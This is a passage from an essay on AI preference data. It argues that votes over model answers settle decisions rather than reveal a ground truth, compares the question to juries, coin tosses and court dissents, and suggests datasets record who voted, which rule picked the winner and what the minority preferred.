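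The appeal to hypothetical agreement has the same weakness as the appeal to idealised preferences, since negotiators might reach several different agreements, or none. Separate systems work well for jokes and recipes but less well for political answers, because the people who read those answers vote, and their votes affect other people. The point about principles is more convincing, but the fewer principles people need to agree on, the more answers will satisfy all of those principles. If both A and B are accurate, fair and clear, the choice between them is still a matter of preference.

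### A ground truth or a decision

A developer could sample people fairly, count their votes honestly and publish the winning answer. Whether that answer is a ground truth depends on the question the vote was meant to settle.

A vote on an immigration figure is at best evidence of the correct figure, and the jury theorem explains when that evidence is good. The vote is like a criminal trial, which can be fair and still convict an innocent person, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the verdict. When Stevenson's two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants, tossing a coin is more like a fair lottery, where the winner is whoever holds the winning ticket. The toss settles where they will eat, but neither friend has to conclude that the chosen restaurant is better.

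Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related distinction between a procedure for reaching decisions and the standard that makes a decision right. They regard the preferences developers collect as information about what matters, but they also hold that norms get their authority from fair agreement. Such agreement is as close as a procedure comes to creating a correct answer. The answer would be correct as a rule for the people who agreed to it, and others could reject it without making a mistake.

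Fairness doesn't always determine a single result either. With the same 1,000 votes, a developer who counts everyone equally chooses A, one who protects the worse-off community chooses B, and one who allows a random choice picks each answer half the time. All three can defend their rules as fair, but at most one result could be the correct ranking of the answers, and the votes cannot show which one, if any.

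Courts face a similar problem. As Xu and colleagues point out, a court has to issue one binding ruling even when its judges disagree, so it follows the majority and publishes the dissenting opinions. Later courts can use the dissents to reconsider the reasoning. A preference dataset could likewise record who voted, what rule decided the winner and how many people preferred something else. A later developer could then apply a different rule to the same votes, which is impossible if the dataset contains only the winning answer.
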